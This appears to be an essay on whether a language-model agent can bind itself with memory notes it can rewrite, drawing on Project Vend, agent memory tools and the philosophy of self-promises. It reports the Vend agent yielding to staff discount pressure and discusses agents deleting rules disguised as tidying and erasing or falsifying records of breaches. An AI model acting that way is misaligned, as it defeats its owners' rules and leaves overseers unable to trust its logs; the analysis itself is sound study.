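# Can a language-model agent bind itself with notes it is free to rewrite?

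## Self-binding, and agents that keep their own notes

A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps instead of answering once. Many agents keep notes that last beyond a single work session. Most notes hold facts, such as a supplier's address, but some hold commitments about what the agent will or will not do later. People have long kept commitments by precommitting, which means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. A note is an odd way to precommit, because the agent that wrote it can usually delete it without penalty.

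Suppose an agent runs a small shop, ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers by chat. One evening it reviews the week's accounts, finds that it sold several things for less than it paid, and writes in its memory "never sell below cost". Two days later a customer offers $30 for a decorative metal cube that cost the shop $40. He is friendly, and he argues that the cube has sat on the shelf for weeks, that he will tell his whole team about the shop, and that the rule was never meant for a case like this. The agent has already read its note. It can refuse him, sell the cube and leave the note in place, or delete the note first and then sell.

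The case closely resembles a real one. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent had tools for keeping notes and for changing prices at the checkout. It priced metal cubes below cost, and staff persuaded it over the chat platform Slack to give them discount codes. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic does not report whether the agent wrote this plan in its notes, so we cannot tell from this episode whether it would have kept to a written rule.

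Andon Labs has since had agents run larger premises. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique where an agent called Luna handles hiring, inventory and pricing. By June, Fortune (2026) was reporting on full shops and cafés run the same way.

### How an agent comes to have notes

In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) explains that an agent's model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding code stores the conversation and sends all of it back each time. The text the model has before it when it chooses its next action is its context. Waites puts its limit at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for current models and perhaps a million for the largest. When a long job nears the limit, software outside the agent typically replaces the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent does not notice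 the change. When Waites triggered a compaction and asked the agent whether it had been through one, it said no and explained away the summary in its own context. It answered correctly once he added a line giving the number of compactions so far.

So a promise that the shop agent makes in conversation may drop out of its context halfway through the day. When a run ends, meaning one stretch of work with a single context, the agent loses everything in that context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that the agents the company hosts for developers lose whatever state they built up in a session when the session ends. The remedy is persistent memory, meaning files or records that a later run can load. The *Default AGENTS.md* for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, tells the agent, "You are a fresh instance each session; continuity lives in these files."

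The model has no direct access to these files. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, loads its memory, runs its tools and can block an action. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which developers can add to their own agents, the model only outputs a command, and the developer's application carries it out. The six commands are for viewing, creating, replacing text, inserting, deleting and renaming.

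In the shop, the agent would have a standing instruction at the top of its context to look at its memory directory before doing anything else. The model sends a request to view the file, and the harness returns the contents. The line "never sell below cost" is now text in the context, a little above the customer's messages. To delete the line from the file, the model sends a replace command that gives the line as the old text and omits the new text. The harness edits the file and confirms. The model then sends a second request, to the checkout, setting the price at $30.

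Nothing in this chain connects the note to the checkout, so the agent could sell at $30 with the line still in place. It needs to delete the line only if it wants later runs to sell cheaply too, or if it prefers a tidy file. Anthropic encourages tidiness. In the tool's description, it tells Claude to keep the directory organised, and in an optional prompt for developers, it adds that Claude may delete files that are no longer relevant. A run that removes an inconvenient rule can therefore look like one that is cleaning up, in the logs and perhaps in its own reasoning. Some harnesses also delay the effect of an edit. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, an entry saved by the company's agent Hermes enters the standing instructions only from the next session onward, so a run that saves a rule there is writing it for later runs.

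### Which files the agent may change

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, separates CLAUDE.md files, in which the user or an organisation writes instructions, from "auto memory", in which Claude writes notes for itself. Claude can edit or delete its own notes at any time, and it will add to a CLAUDE.md file when the user asks. It sorts its notes into four kinds (facts about the user, corrections, project matters and pointers to outside information), none of which is specifically for promises about its own conduct.

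Anthropic classes both sorts of file as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude reads them and tries to comply, but compliance isn't guaranteed. Blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides requires a permission setting or a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point. A hook that compared each price with the purchase cost would stop the $30 sale even after the agent had deleted its note.

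Developers using Anthropic's hosted agents attach each memory store to a session as a directory and set one permission for the whole store. The permission is either read-and-write, which is the default, or read-only, in which case the file system rejects the agent's edits. The agent cannot change a rule in a read-only store, but it also cannot have written the rule in that session. An agent can write a rule that later runs cannot change if the developer gives one run write access to a store and then attaches that store read-only to every later run.

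OpenClaw places looser limits on its agent. Its workspace holds the operating instructions (AGENTS.md), a description of the agent's persona and boundaries (SOUL.md), and a file of lasting facts and decisions (MEMORY.md). The agent may change SOUL.md if it tells the user, but that requirement is itself a line in AGENTS.md, which is in the same workspace. Configuration and credentials are in a separate directory, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that the workspace is only a default location and that the agent's tools can reach the rest of the computer unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines them.

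An agent may also acquire notes that it did not decide to write during any run. OpenAI's *Memories* describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, can turn earlier conversations into memory files in the background. Those files may or may not include a promise made in one of the conversations.

### Ulysses and the theory of precommitment

The standard example of self-binding is from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck. Circe has warned him, so he has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and refuse any order he gives to change course. When he hears the song, he wants to go to the Sirens but can't.

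The economist Robert Strotz referred to the story at the start of a 1956 article about a planner whose preferences change over time. For example, a human shopkeeper might count anything that is not immediate at half its value. On Monday she considers what to do if a customer asks for a below-cost price on Friday. The customer's goodwill would be worth 6 to her on Friday, and the lost profit would cost her 10 the week after. On Monday both are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and resolves to refuse. On Friday the goodwill is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and sells, even though she has learned nothing new. A planner who discounts the future at a constant rate never reverses a decision in this way. Strotz thought other planners could sensibly either bind their later selves in advance or make only those plans that their later selves will carry out.

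The shop agent's decisions change for a different reason. Its later run may be the same model with the same dispositions but different text in its context. The model favours the rule when the context contains the week's accounts, but may favour the sale when it contains a customer's arguments. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made its shopkeeper far too willing to grant customers' requests, which would be a standing weakness that shows only when a customer is present. This makes the agent more like Ulysses, who expected the Sirens' song to sway him, than like Strotz's planner, whose preferences change simply because time passes.

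Thomas Schelling approached self-binding through bargaining in a 1956 essay, which he expanded in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up an option, as long as the other side can see that the option is gone. A general who burns the bridges behind his army cannot retreat, so the enemy has to plan for a fight to the end. If customers can see that a shop cannot sell below $40, those willing to pay $40 will pay it, because haggling would be pointless.

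For Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), self-binding is a remedy for imperfect rationality. People are rational enough to make a plan and to foresee that weakness of will may take them off it, so they arrange matters beforehand and get by indirect means what a perfectly rational being would simply do. One of his examples is a smoker who tells her friends that she is giving up, so that a relapse will cost her some of their respect. (He later doubted how far the idea extends to constitutions, which often bind people other than their makers.)

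In all these cases the later self cannot easily undo the arrangement. Ulysses cannot reach the knots, and the men who can will not obey him. The army would have to rebuild the bridge, and the smoker cannot make her friends forget. An arrangement can work if going back is more trouble than the temptation is worth, even when the act remains possible, as it does for the smoker, who can still buy cigarettes. By this standard the shop agent's note is hardly a self-binding device, because the agent can undo it with one command or just ignore it. Some philosophers deny that anyone can bind himself, on the ground that whoever creates the bond can always release himself from it.

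Strotz and Schelling also used commitment for different purposes. Strotz's planner binds herself against her own change of mind, so the commitment has to work on her later self, even if nobody else knows of it. Schelling's negotiator wants to influence someone else, who has to know of the commitment and believe it. The shop agent's note might do either job without the other, so success at one is no evidence of success at the other. A private line in a memory file could keep the agent from giving in without discouraging hagglers. A notice to customers that the shop never sells below cost could deter most hagglers even if the agent would give in to the first one who pressed it.

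### Binding, revocation, lapse and release

Call the line in the shop's memory a self-written commitment: a note in which an agent states what its later runs will or will not do. It is binding if it makes a later run less likely to do the excluded act when that run would otherwise prefer it. Let T be a situation in which a run that had never had the note would prefer to sell the cube for $30. The note is binding if

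P(sale | T, the agent wrote the note) < P(sale | T, the agent never wrote it)

and the size of the gap is the strength of the bond. The restriction to T matters. A shop can go a year without a below-cost sale because nobody asked for one, and in that year the note has bound nothing. The comparison also turns on whether the agent ever wrote the line, whatever has become of it since, so a run that deletes it and then sells counts against it. And binding comes in degrees. A note that brings the chance of a sale down from six in ten to four in ten does bind, if weakly.

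Revocation is a decision to cancel or weaken the commitment. The later run revokes the commitment if it deletes the line, edits it to "never sell below cost, except to regular customers", or overrides it by selling below cost while leaving the line intact.

In a lapse, the commitment stops having an effect without any such decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to Claude's notes at the start of a conversation, whichever comes first. If the shop agent worked this way and its rule were on line 230, the next run could quote $30 without having loaded the rule it was breaking. The customer could not tell this lapse from a revocation. The discount codes that came back within days in Anthropic's office may have been either one, though Anthropic does say that memory was a substantial problem for that agent. The difference matters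 for any remedy, because a penalty for deleting the rule has no effect on a run that never loaded it.

Release means that someone entitled to end a commitment ends it. If the shop's owner tells the agent to clear old stock at any price, the $30 sale breaks no commitment. A customer isn't entitled to release the agent, though he may claim to be. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that during the second phase of the office shop, staff manipulated a vote on a name for the shop's new manager, another AI agent, until the shopkeeper announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to take the post back. A release is reliable only to the extent that the agent can tell who is giving it. If the agent itself is entitled to give the release, then release is the same as revocation, and the agent can end the commitment whenever it likes.

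Suppose the line survives and the later run reads it. If the run judges a $30 sale to be a mistake, it will refuse, as it would have without the line. If it judges the sale to be a good idea, it can delete the line. The price seems to depend on the run's judgement in both cases. The second phase in Anthropic's office gives this some support. Two of Anthropic's changes, neither of which involved a promise, were to let the shopkeeper always see what it had paid for its stock and to make it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic counted such enforced procedures among the most effective changes. The manager agent did set a rule against "pricing under 50% margin", and discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. This evidence is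 only a hint, because Anthropic had also moved to newer models and changed much else.

But this argument depends on the run forming its judgement first and consulting the note afterwards. In fact, the line is in the context the whole time, along with everything the customer has written, and all of it shapes the judgement. Does the line then add anything to the refusal, or would the later run's own judgement have led it to refuse anyway, given the costs but no promise on file?

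## Whether a promise that one can cancel oneself is a promise at all

The line might add something if the later run were obliged to follow it, as a person is obliged to keep a promise. Thomas Hobbes (1651) argued against obligations of this kind in *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan*. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes concluded that the law never bound him: "he is free, that can be free when he will". He then extended the point to everyone. Whoever can bind can also release, so a man who is bound only to himself is not bound. Like the sovereign, the shop agent made its rule and can delete it, so by Hobbes's reasoning it was free to sell the cube for $30 even while the line was in the file.

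Hobbes used "bound" to mean "under an obligation". A note can bind in another sense, by making a below-cost sale less likely, without obliging anyone. A smoker's sticky note that reads "you always regret this" may work that way.

The philosopher Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in 1959. Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out his three premises, which come to this:

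1. Whenever A owes B a duty, B holds a right against A.
2. Whoever holds a right against A can give it up, and A is then free of the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

If A and B are the same person and he owes himself a duty, then he holds a right against himself (by 1) and can give it up (by 2), which 3 rules out. So there are no duties to oneself. Singer thought there were no promises to oneself either, and that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing a settled determination to do it.

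Singer's conclusion leaves a great deal standing, because it covers only what people owe to themselves. If I promise you that I won't smoke this week, the duty concerns my own body but I owe it to you. The shop agent may likewise owe it to the shop's owner not to give away stock, and it cannot end that duty by deleting a line from its own memory. Only the extra obligation that the note might create is in doubt. (All this supposes that a language-model agent can have obligations, which is itself open to question. If it can't, Hobbes and Singer are right about it for a less interesting reason.)

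### Obligations that last until someone ends them

Most of Singer's critics keep the third premise and reject one of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces their reply to Kant, who separated duties that others can enforce and waive, such as paying a debt, from duties that require the right motive, such as respecting one's neighbour. No one can waive a duty of the second kind, so a person might owe himself respect and be unable to release himself from that duty. This reply does little to support promises to oneself, because a promise is the standard example of a duty that somebody can waive. Margaret Paton and Alison Hills both defend unwaivable duties to oneself, but according to Muñoz both concede that a promise to oneself creates no obligation.

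A defender of self-promises therefore has to attack the third premise, for which Singer offered little support beyond calling it essential to the nature of obligation. G. A. Cohen replied to Hobbes in 1996 that a law covering the sovereign applies to him until he repeals it, so being able to free himself doesn't make him free already. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, makes the same reply about promises. If you have promised me a lift, I can release you whenever I like, but nobody infers that you had no obligation before I did. Rosati sees no reason to infer it when the person who made the promise is also the one who can waive it.

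In *Promises to the Self* (2009), Allen Habib gives the example of an army paymaster who, on payday, owes herself her wages just as she owes the other soldiers theirs. One person can therefore be both debtor and creditor. But the army created this debt, and its rules determine what she has to do. Habib's remark about clergy is closer to the agent's case. Most churches impose duties on their clergy alone and also let them leave the priesthood, so a priest has these duties even though he could end them by resigning.

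Muñoz also asks whether Hobbes's principle might be a truth of logic. Writing ◊p for "p is permissible", he translates it as

◊◊p → ◊p

which means that if it is permissible to make something permissible, it is permissible already. His counterexample is a neighbour's bicycle. I may ask Carol for it, and if she agrees I may ride it, but it doesn't follow that I may take it without asking. The shop has the same structure. In W1 the rule is in force and the cube is on the shelf. In W2 the agent has deleted the rule and the cube is still there. In W3 it has deleted the rule and sold the cube for $30. The rules in force in W1 allow the agent to move to W2, and those in force in W2 allow it to move to W3. They differ over the sale itself, which W1's rules forbid and W2's do not.

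This shows that Hobbes's principle fails for obligations in general. It is weaker evidence about obligations to oneself, because the bicycle case requires Carol's consent and the cube case requires no one's. The paymaster and priest cases also depend on an institution that determines what their duties are and how they end, which a silent vow lacks. Deleting the agent's note is at least a definite act, though the agent performs it alone.

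### Obligations and reasons

Suppose, then, that the agent has an obligation until it deletes the line from its notes. Muñoz grants that such an obligation may give the agent no reason to comply. If a sovereign wants to drop litter and his own law forbids it, the law counts against littering while it stands, but not against repealing it and then littering. If he can repeal the law freely, he never has to give up anything he wants.

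Muñoz thinks this can also happen between two people. I promise to drive you home from the airport, knowing that you would cheerfully let me off if I phoned. I owe you the lift, but in his view the promise gives me no reason to drive, since I could just as well phone. He relies on a principle he calls Stability: a reason against an act cannot lose its force if I do the act. My duty to you vanishes if I phone and you let me off, so he counts it as unstable.

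Schaab replies in *Binding Oneself* that the airport promise passes this test. If I neither drive nor phone, you are left at the kerb and I have broken my word. Asking for release would have ended my duty, but simply failing to turn up would not. Schaab also doubts that a duty could exist without giving a reason, because nobody could be blamed for breaking such a duty. It makes no sense to blame someone for an act while granting that he had good enough reason to do it.

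Schaab seems right about the airport, but the shop agent has no friend to phone. It can release itself as quickly as it can send a command, and unless something limits when that release counts, Muñoz's concession applies to it in full.

The agent's power to cancel its promise does not imply that it has no obligation, for the reason Cohen gave, although Hobbes and Singer concluded that it has none. A separate claim is that the agent has an obligation which ends when it releases itself. This claim is still tenable as long as there is some difference between releasing oneself from a promise and breaking it.

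Neither Hobbes nor Singer gives any grounds for the remaining claim, that the note has no effect on conduct. People often ignore real obligations, and a resolution that obliges nobody can still keep a smoker off cigarettes. Singer's "settled determination" might affect conduct considerably. Muñoz's concession concerns what an agent has reason to do, which doesn't establish what the agent will do. A model that reads "never sell below cost" might refuse the $30 without considering whether the line obliges it, or might sell despite concluding that it does. Only comparing later runs with and without the note can show whether it affects what the model does.

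### Release and breach

Rosati thinks the real difficulty for self-promises is telling release from breach, and that defenders can resolve it. Suppose one run of the shop agent deletes the line and then sets the price at $30, while another, facing the same customer, sets the same price without deleting the line. Both have revoked the commitment. Did the run that deleted the line honor the commitment in some way that the other did not?

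In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Muñoz argues that a person who chooses to do what his right against himself forbids has already waived that right. He compares such rights to a fragile glass that turns to stone whenever something is about to hit it. On this view the two runs are alike, because each released itself by choosing to sell, and the deletion only recorded that release. A problem with this view is that nobody could ever break a promise to himself, and Paul Schofield objects that we might as well deny that duties like these are duties at all.

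Cohen's reply to Hobbes supports the opposite conclusion, because it requires an actual repeal. Hobbes wrote that only another law can abrogate a law, so a sovereign who merely ignores his statute has not repealed it. On this view, the run that deleted the line released itself from its promise, while the run that just sold the cube broke it. But if both acted from the same wish to please the same customer, it is hard to believe that deleting the line a few seconds before the sale makes all the difference, just as we would not excuse a smoker who said "I release myself" before each cigarette.

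Several philosophers therefore put conditions on release. Yuliya Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, argues that release must be autonomous to count. In her example, as Schaab recounts it, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, while a leading scientist does the same after deciding that the possible discovery is worth the risk. Only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. New information can matter too. In one of Schaab's examples, someone promises himself to save money for a laptop, then learns that his salary is going up and that he can afford it now. He seems entitled to drop the promise, and he isn't just giving in.

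These arguments are about people, and applying them to software is an extension. In the shop's case, they imply that deleting the line is neither necessary nor sufficient for release. If the run deletes it because the customer is friendly and persistent, while nothing about the cube or its cost has changed, the run resembles the medical student. If it learns that the supplier has cut the price of new cubes to $20, so that the one on the shelf will never fetch $40, it has the same kind of reason as the saver. A deletion at the weekly review, with the accounts in the context and no customer waiting, is more plausibly a release than one made in the middle of haggling, although the harness carries out both in the same way.

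Schaab points out that a release from a promise does not change the status of what someone did before it. An agent that sells the cube and then deletes the rule has broken its promise, even if deleting the rule was reasonable.

However philosophers judge the two runs, only the one that deleted the line also ended the rule for later runs. An agent that always released itself by deleting the rule before a sale would therefore do more harm to its commitments than one that sometimes broke the rule but left it in its notes.

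### One party or two

The discussion so far has treated the agent as a single party that makes a promise and later wants to get out of it. But OpenClaw's default instructions tell its agent that it is a fresh instance in each session. If the earlier and later runs are different parties, the power to cancel the promise might belong to someone other than the later run.

If the later run owes its compliance to the earlier run, which has ended, the commitment seems to outlast the only party able to cancel it. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, treats a promise to someone who has died or is out of reach as an exceptional case, since that person cannot grant release. Daniel Kading used deathbed promises against Singer. Muñoz answered that they have no counterpart in a single life, because nobody outlives himself and then breaks a promise to his dead past self. An agent made up of separate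 runs could do this, since a later run could break a promise to an earlier run that has ended.

On this reading, the later run never promised anything. The earlier run wrote down what somebody else would do, and I can't put you under an obligation by promising that you will behave. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) discusses the same complaint about constitutions. Rothwell holds that a commitment need not be self-imposed, and that whether someone is committed is often outside their control. If she is right, the note might commit the later run after all, but the earlier run's authority would have to come from somewhere. The most likely source is an instruction from the shop's owner to follow the notes, which the owner can withdraw.

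Hobbes's passage on conquest fits the later run better than the one about repeal. He wrote that when a sovereign conquers a country and keeps governing it by its old laws, those laws become the conqueror's own, because the legislator is whoever keeps them in force now. Elsewhere in the chapter he allows that a sovereign's silence can mean consent. A later run that can edit the file, but reads the line and leaves it there, is rather like the conqueror. If it has adopted the rule, it can also repeal it. Splitting the agent into two parties therefore gains little, because the later run either has no promise to keep or has made the promise its own and can release itself from it.

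Schofield tries to find a position between treating a person as one party and treating him as two. He holds that a person lasts over time but sees his life from different perspectives, and that he can owe something to his later self. He cannot waive this duty now because he does not yet occupy the later perspective, and it can only be waived from there. In the shop, the run that serves the customer on Wednesday might have a duty not to sell at a loss, owed to the run that has to balance the accounts on Friday. Muñoz objects that this would forbid sensible sacrifices. A person could not agree to have his wisdom teeth out, because he could not release himself from the duty to spare his later self the groggy afternoon. Similarly, the shop agent could never take a loss that made more work for Friday's run, even if it left the shop better off by the end of the month. Besides, a duty to Friday's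 run would exist whether or not anyone had written a note, so it doesn't explain what the note contributes.

Schaab places the different perspectives within one person at the same time. Someone who is both a philosopher and a keen player of video games may owe it to himself, as a philosopher, to finish a paper. The wish to play is not a motive he has as a philosopher, so it cannot release him. This fits the shop agent well. If the agent made its rule as a shopkeeper, a helpful assistant's wish to please the customer would be the wrong motive for cancelling it, however many runs had passed in between. But this assumes that a language model has roles with ends of their own, which nobody has shown. Even if it does, the agent can still delete the rule while acting in any of its roles.

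### A parliament and its successors

The British Parliament is a body of this kind. Its members change completely over the decades, yet the law treats it as one continuing institution. Parliament can repeal a statute it passed a century ago, but the statute was still law until the repeal and people had to obey it, as Cohen's reply to Hobbes would lead us to expect. Parliament differs from the shop agent, though, because it has to repeal a statute in public and through a set procedure, and judges go on applying the statute until it does. The shop agent makes the rule, interprets it and decides whether to apply it, all during one conversation with a customer.

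H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), distinguished two ways a parliament could have unlimited power. It might have continuing sovereignty, meaning that it can make or repeal any law at any time, and its only limit is that it cannot bind later parliaments. Or its sovereignty might be self-embracing, meaning that it can also limit its own power permanently, and would have less power after doing so. Hart thought both arrangements coherent. He argued that which one a country has depends on the rule its courts and officials accept, and that in Britain they accepted continuing sovereignty.

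An agent whose runs can all edit its memory has the continuing kind. One run can write "no later run may delete this", but a later run can delete that sentence along with the rule it protects. The agent would have the self-embracing kind only if its harness let one run lock an entry against all later runs. As with Hart's parliament, the practice of the surrounding system determines which kind it has, and the agent cannot change that by wording the note more firmly.

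## How an intention that nothing enforces can still guide action

A rule in an agent's notes may affect how a later run reasons, even though that run can delete the rule however firmly it is worded. Philosophers and economists have studied this kind of influence mainly in drinkers, smokers and dieters, who sometimes keep rules that nobody would punish them for breaking.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines a diner who likes wine but wants to work in the evening, so she has a policy of stopping at one glass. Most of the time she prefers one glass to two. When someone offers her a second, she prefers two, just this once. Philosophers usually count an act as rational if it fits what the person most values at the time, and by that standard she should drink the second glass.

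Bratman's first answer is that people can't decide everything afresh, and a plan helps them coordinate their days only if it stays mostly the same. So even when someone reconsiders a plan, she should presume in its favour, as long as she trusts the way she came to adopt it. This presumption is weak, and a definite preference for something else normally defeats it. Bratman warns against "policy worship", which is sticking to a plan merely because it is one's plan. But the diner knows that she would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. He thinks this knowledge removes the authority her present preference would otherwise have. He also argues that the policy has the better claim to represent where she stands, since it organises her conduct over months and her wish for a second glass concerns one evening.

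The shop agent could reason in the same way about the $30 offer if it expected to regret the sale. But the diner herself will be at her desk an hour later, whereas the run that sells the cube may have ended before another run does the accounts on Friday. Bratman's argument needs an agent that identifies with the later point of view. A run that thinks of Friday's run as itself would qualify, and so might one that cares how the shop's month turns out. The agent must also actually expect the regret, so if it thinks Friday's run will be pleased that the cube has finally gone, the argument gives it no reason to refuse.

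### Refusing to reopen the question

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton focuses more on whether the tempted person starts deliberating at all. He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms to defeat the contrary inclinations she expects to have. She keeps it mainly by refusing to reconsider it. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while she thinks, which Holton compares to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. She can safely rehearse the resolution by reminding herself of it, and perhaps of her reasons, while leaving it in force.

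Part of Holton's evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, whether they saw one cookie or two. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and now and then reminded themselves what they were waiting for. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies made the children reconsider. It may instead have made them hungrier, which would fit the results just as well.

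The shop agent can't avoid seeing the customer's messages, because they stay in its context, but it may have some control over what it does with them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An agent can use that reasoning to rehearse the rule, for example by writing "the rule covers this, so quote $40". If it asks "would an exception be justified here?" instead, it has suspended the rule, and what it writes next will be a response to the customer's argument.

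Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) distinguish two principles about forming an intention that one expects would not survive reconsideration. The stricter principle forbids any intention that I believe I should revise if I were to reconsider it when the time came to act. The weaker one forbids only an intention that I believe I should both reconsider and revise. Under the weaker principle, an agent may sensibly write "never sell below cost" while knowing that a clever customer could argue a later run out of it, provided it would be reasonable for that run not to consider the argument.

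In a later book, Holton treats a resolution as two intentions: to do something, and not to let that first intention be deflected. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. The objection plainly applies in the shop, where "do not reopen the pricing rule during a conversation with a customer" would be one more line in the same file, as easy to delete as the rule. The extra line might still help by interrupting the run before it has worked through the customer's case.

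### The toxin puzzle

Bratman and Holton both discuss people who are better off for keeping their resolutions. Gregory Kavka devised a case in which someone gains from having an intention but would gain nothing by carrying it out. As Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, quotes it, a billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You needn't actually drink it, and you may change your mind once you have the money. The difficulty arises like this:

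1. The payment depends only on what you intend at midnight, so at midnight you want to intend to drink.
2. By the afternoon the money is either in your account or it isn't, and drinking can't change that.
3. In the afternoon you will therefore have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
4. You can foresee all this at midnight.
5. You can't intend to do something that you are sure you won't do, so you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

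Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, he also ruled out "gimmicks" for producing the intention, which leaves people with only the intention itself to guide what they do. An agent whose notes nothing protects is in the same position.

The best-known dissenters are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who defend what McClennen calls resolute choice, which means adopting the plan that is best overall and then carrying it out, even if some other act looks better when the time comes. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) describes the choice at midnight as one between intending to do what is best for you tomorrow afternoon and intending not to do it. You should pick whichever intention leaves you better off overall, and the second is worth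 a million dollars. Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* quotes Gauthier's limit on this view, that keeping a commitment is rational only if you expect your life to go better by keeping it than it would have gone had you never made it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions.

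Bratman's appeal to regret leads to the opposite answer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the condition that you would be glad in the end if you stuck to the plan and sorry if you abandoned it. Someone who took the money and poured the toxin away would be rich and well, and would not be sorry, so the plan to drink it fails the second part of the condition.

The two tests can also disagree in the shop. Suppose hagglers who heard of the rule have stayed away this month, saving the shop $300 in discounts. A customer now offers $30 for a cube that nobody else will ever buy, and the sale would stay secret and set no precedent. Under Gauthier's test, the agent should refuse, because it would still be $270 better off than if it had never adopted the rule. Under Bratman's, it should sell, because nobody would later regret the sale. Usually, though, the shop benefits from refusing, just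 as the diner benefits from not drinking the wine, so both tests favour keeping the rule.

Step 5 of the puzzle depends on what you can predict about yourself. If training had firmly disposed a model to do whatever its notes commit it to, an earlier run could expect a later one to drink, and so could intend it. One objection to resolute choice in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes is that it makes a person too much like a machine locked into a plan. The shop agent, though a machine, is not locked into this plan.

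### One breach as evidence of the next

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that a tempted person has her own reason to follow a personal rule, because she treats each choice as a precedent. A dieter, for example, refuses today's dessert because eating it would make her expect to eat tomorrow's too, which would put the whole diet at risk.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004) turned this into an economic model in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. The person in the model learns how strong her will is only when she is tempted. Afterwards she can't recall how strong the temptation felt, but she may remember what she did, so she judges her willpower by her past conduct. If she remembers giving in, she won't try to resist next time, and that prospect gives a weak-willed person a reason to hold out now.

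In simple form, the agent should keep the rule if

g < Δp × V

where g is the gain from breaking the rule now, Δp is the resulting fall in the probability that later runs comply, and V is the value of their compliance. The shop has already paid for the cube, so if nobody else wants it, a sale brings in $30 that the shop would not otherwise have. Say that later compliance is worth $200, because it stops other runs from giving away stock, and that a breach would lower its probability from 0.9 to 0.7. Selling gains 30 and loses 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the run should refuse. If the breach lowered the probability by less than 0.15, it should sell.

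An experiment by Kirby and Guastello, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, gives some support to the idea that people link their choices in this way. Each subject preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both payments were ten days later. When the experimenters told subjects that they would face the same choice four more times over the next 40 days, and could choose differently each time, 33% switched to waiting for the larger sum. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46% switched, though the sample was too small for the difference between the two percentages to be significant.

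The model fits the shop agent in one respect. A later run can't see what made the sale attractive to an earlier one, but it can read that the cube sold for $30. A breach may not lower later compliance by as much as 0.2, though. Holton points out that many smokers quit only after several failed attempts, so a lapse needn't rule out later success. A run that reads "sold a cube for $30 on Wednesday" might take such sales to be the shop's practice. If the entry includes "this was a mistake", reading it could make later runs more careful, and Δp would be negative.

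### Erasing the evidence

The breach has to come to a later run's attention to have any of these effects. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this by multiplying what is at stake by λ, the probability that the person later recalls the lapse. Their full condition for a weak-willed person to hold out is

c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλ[V(ρ⁺) − V(ρ⁻)]

The left side is the pull of giving in. It equals the discomfort of resisting (c), which temptation magnifies because β is less than 1, minus the benefit of having resisted (B − b). On the right, δ discounts the future, and the bracket is the difference between how the next period goes if she thinks well of her willpower and how it goes if she thinks badly of it. In the shop's simpler version, the run should keep the rule if g < λ × Δp × V. With the numbers above, this becomes 30 < λ × 40, which holds only if λ is more than 0.75. An agent that can sell the cube and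 then delete every trace of the sale can bring λ close to zero, and the sale then barely reduces its later compliance.

Editable memory also makes a record of good conduct less informative. Suppose a later run starts out thinking that the shop's runs are equally likely to be firm, meaning they always refuse, or weak, meaning they refuse half the time. If nobody can erase anything, a record that shows a refusal raises the probability that they are firm to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. If weak runs always disguise their breaches as refusals, the same record leaves the probability at one-half. The agent then has little reason to keep the rule for the sake of its reputation.

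People can erase their records too, and Bénabou and Tirole ask why anyone would keep an honest diary. In their model, a true entry takes some effort, a convincing false one usually takes more, and a blank page takes none. If faking an entry takes enough effort, a person who held out writes it down and a person who gave in leaves the page blank, so she can later infer from a blank page that she gave in. The shop agent could similarly record each day whether it had kept the rule. But a model can write "no sales below cost today" as easily when it is false as when it is true, so the entry would be good evidence only if later runs could check it against something else, such as the checkout's own sales log.

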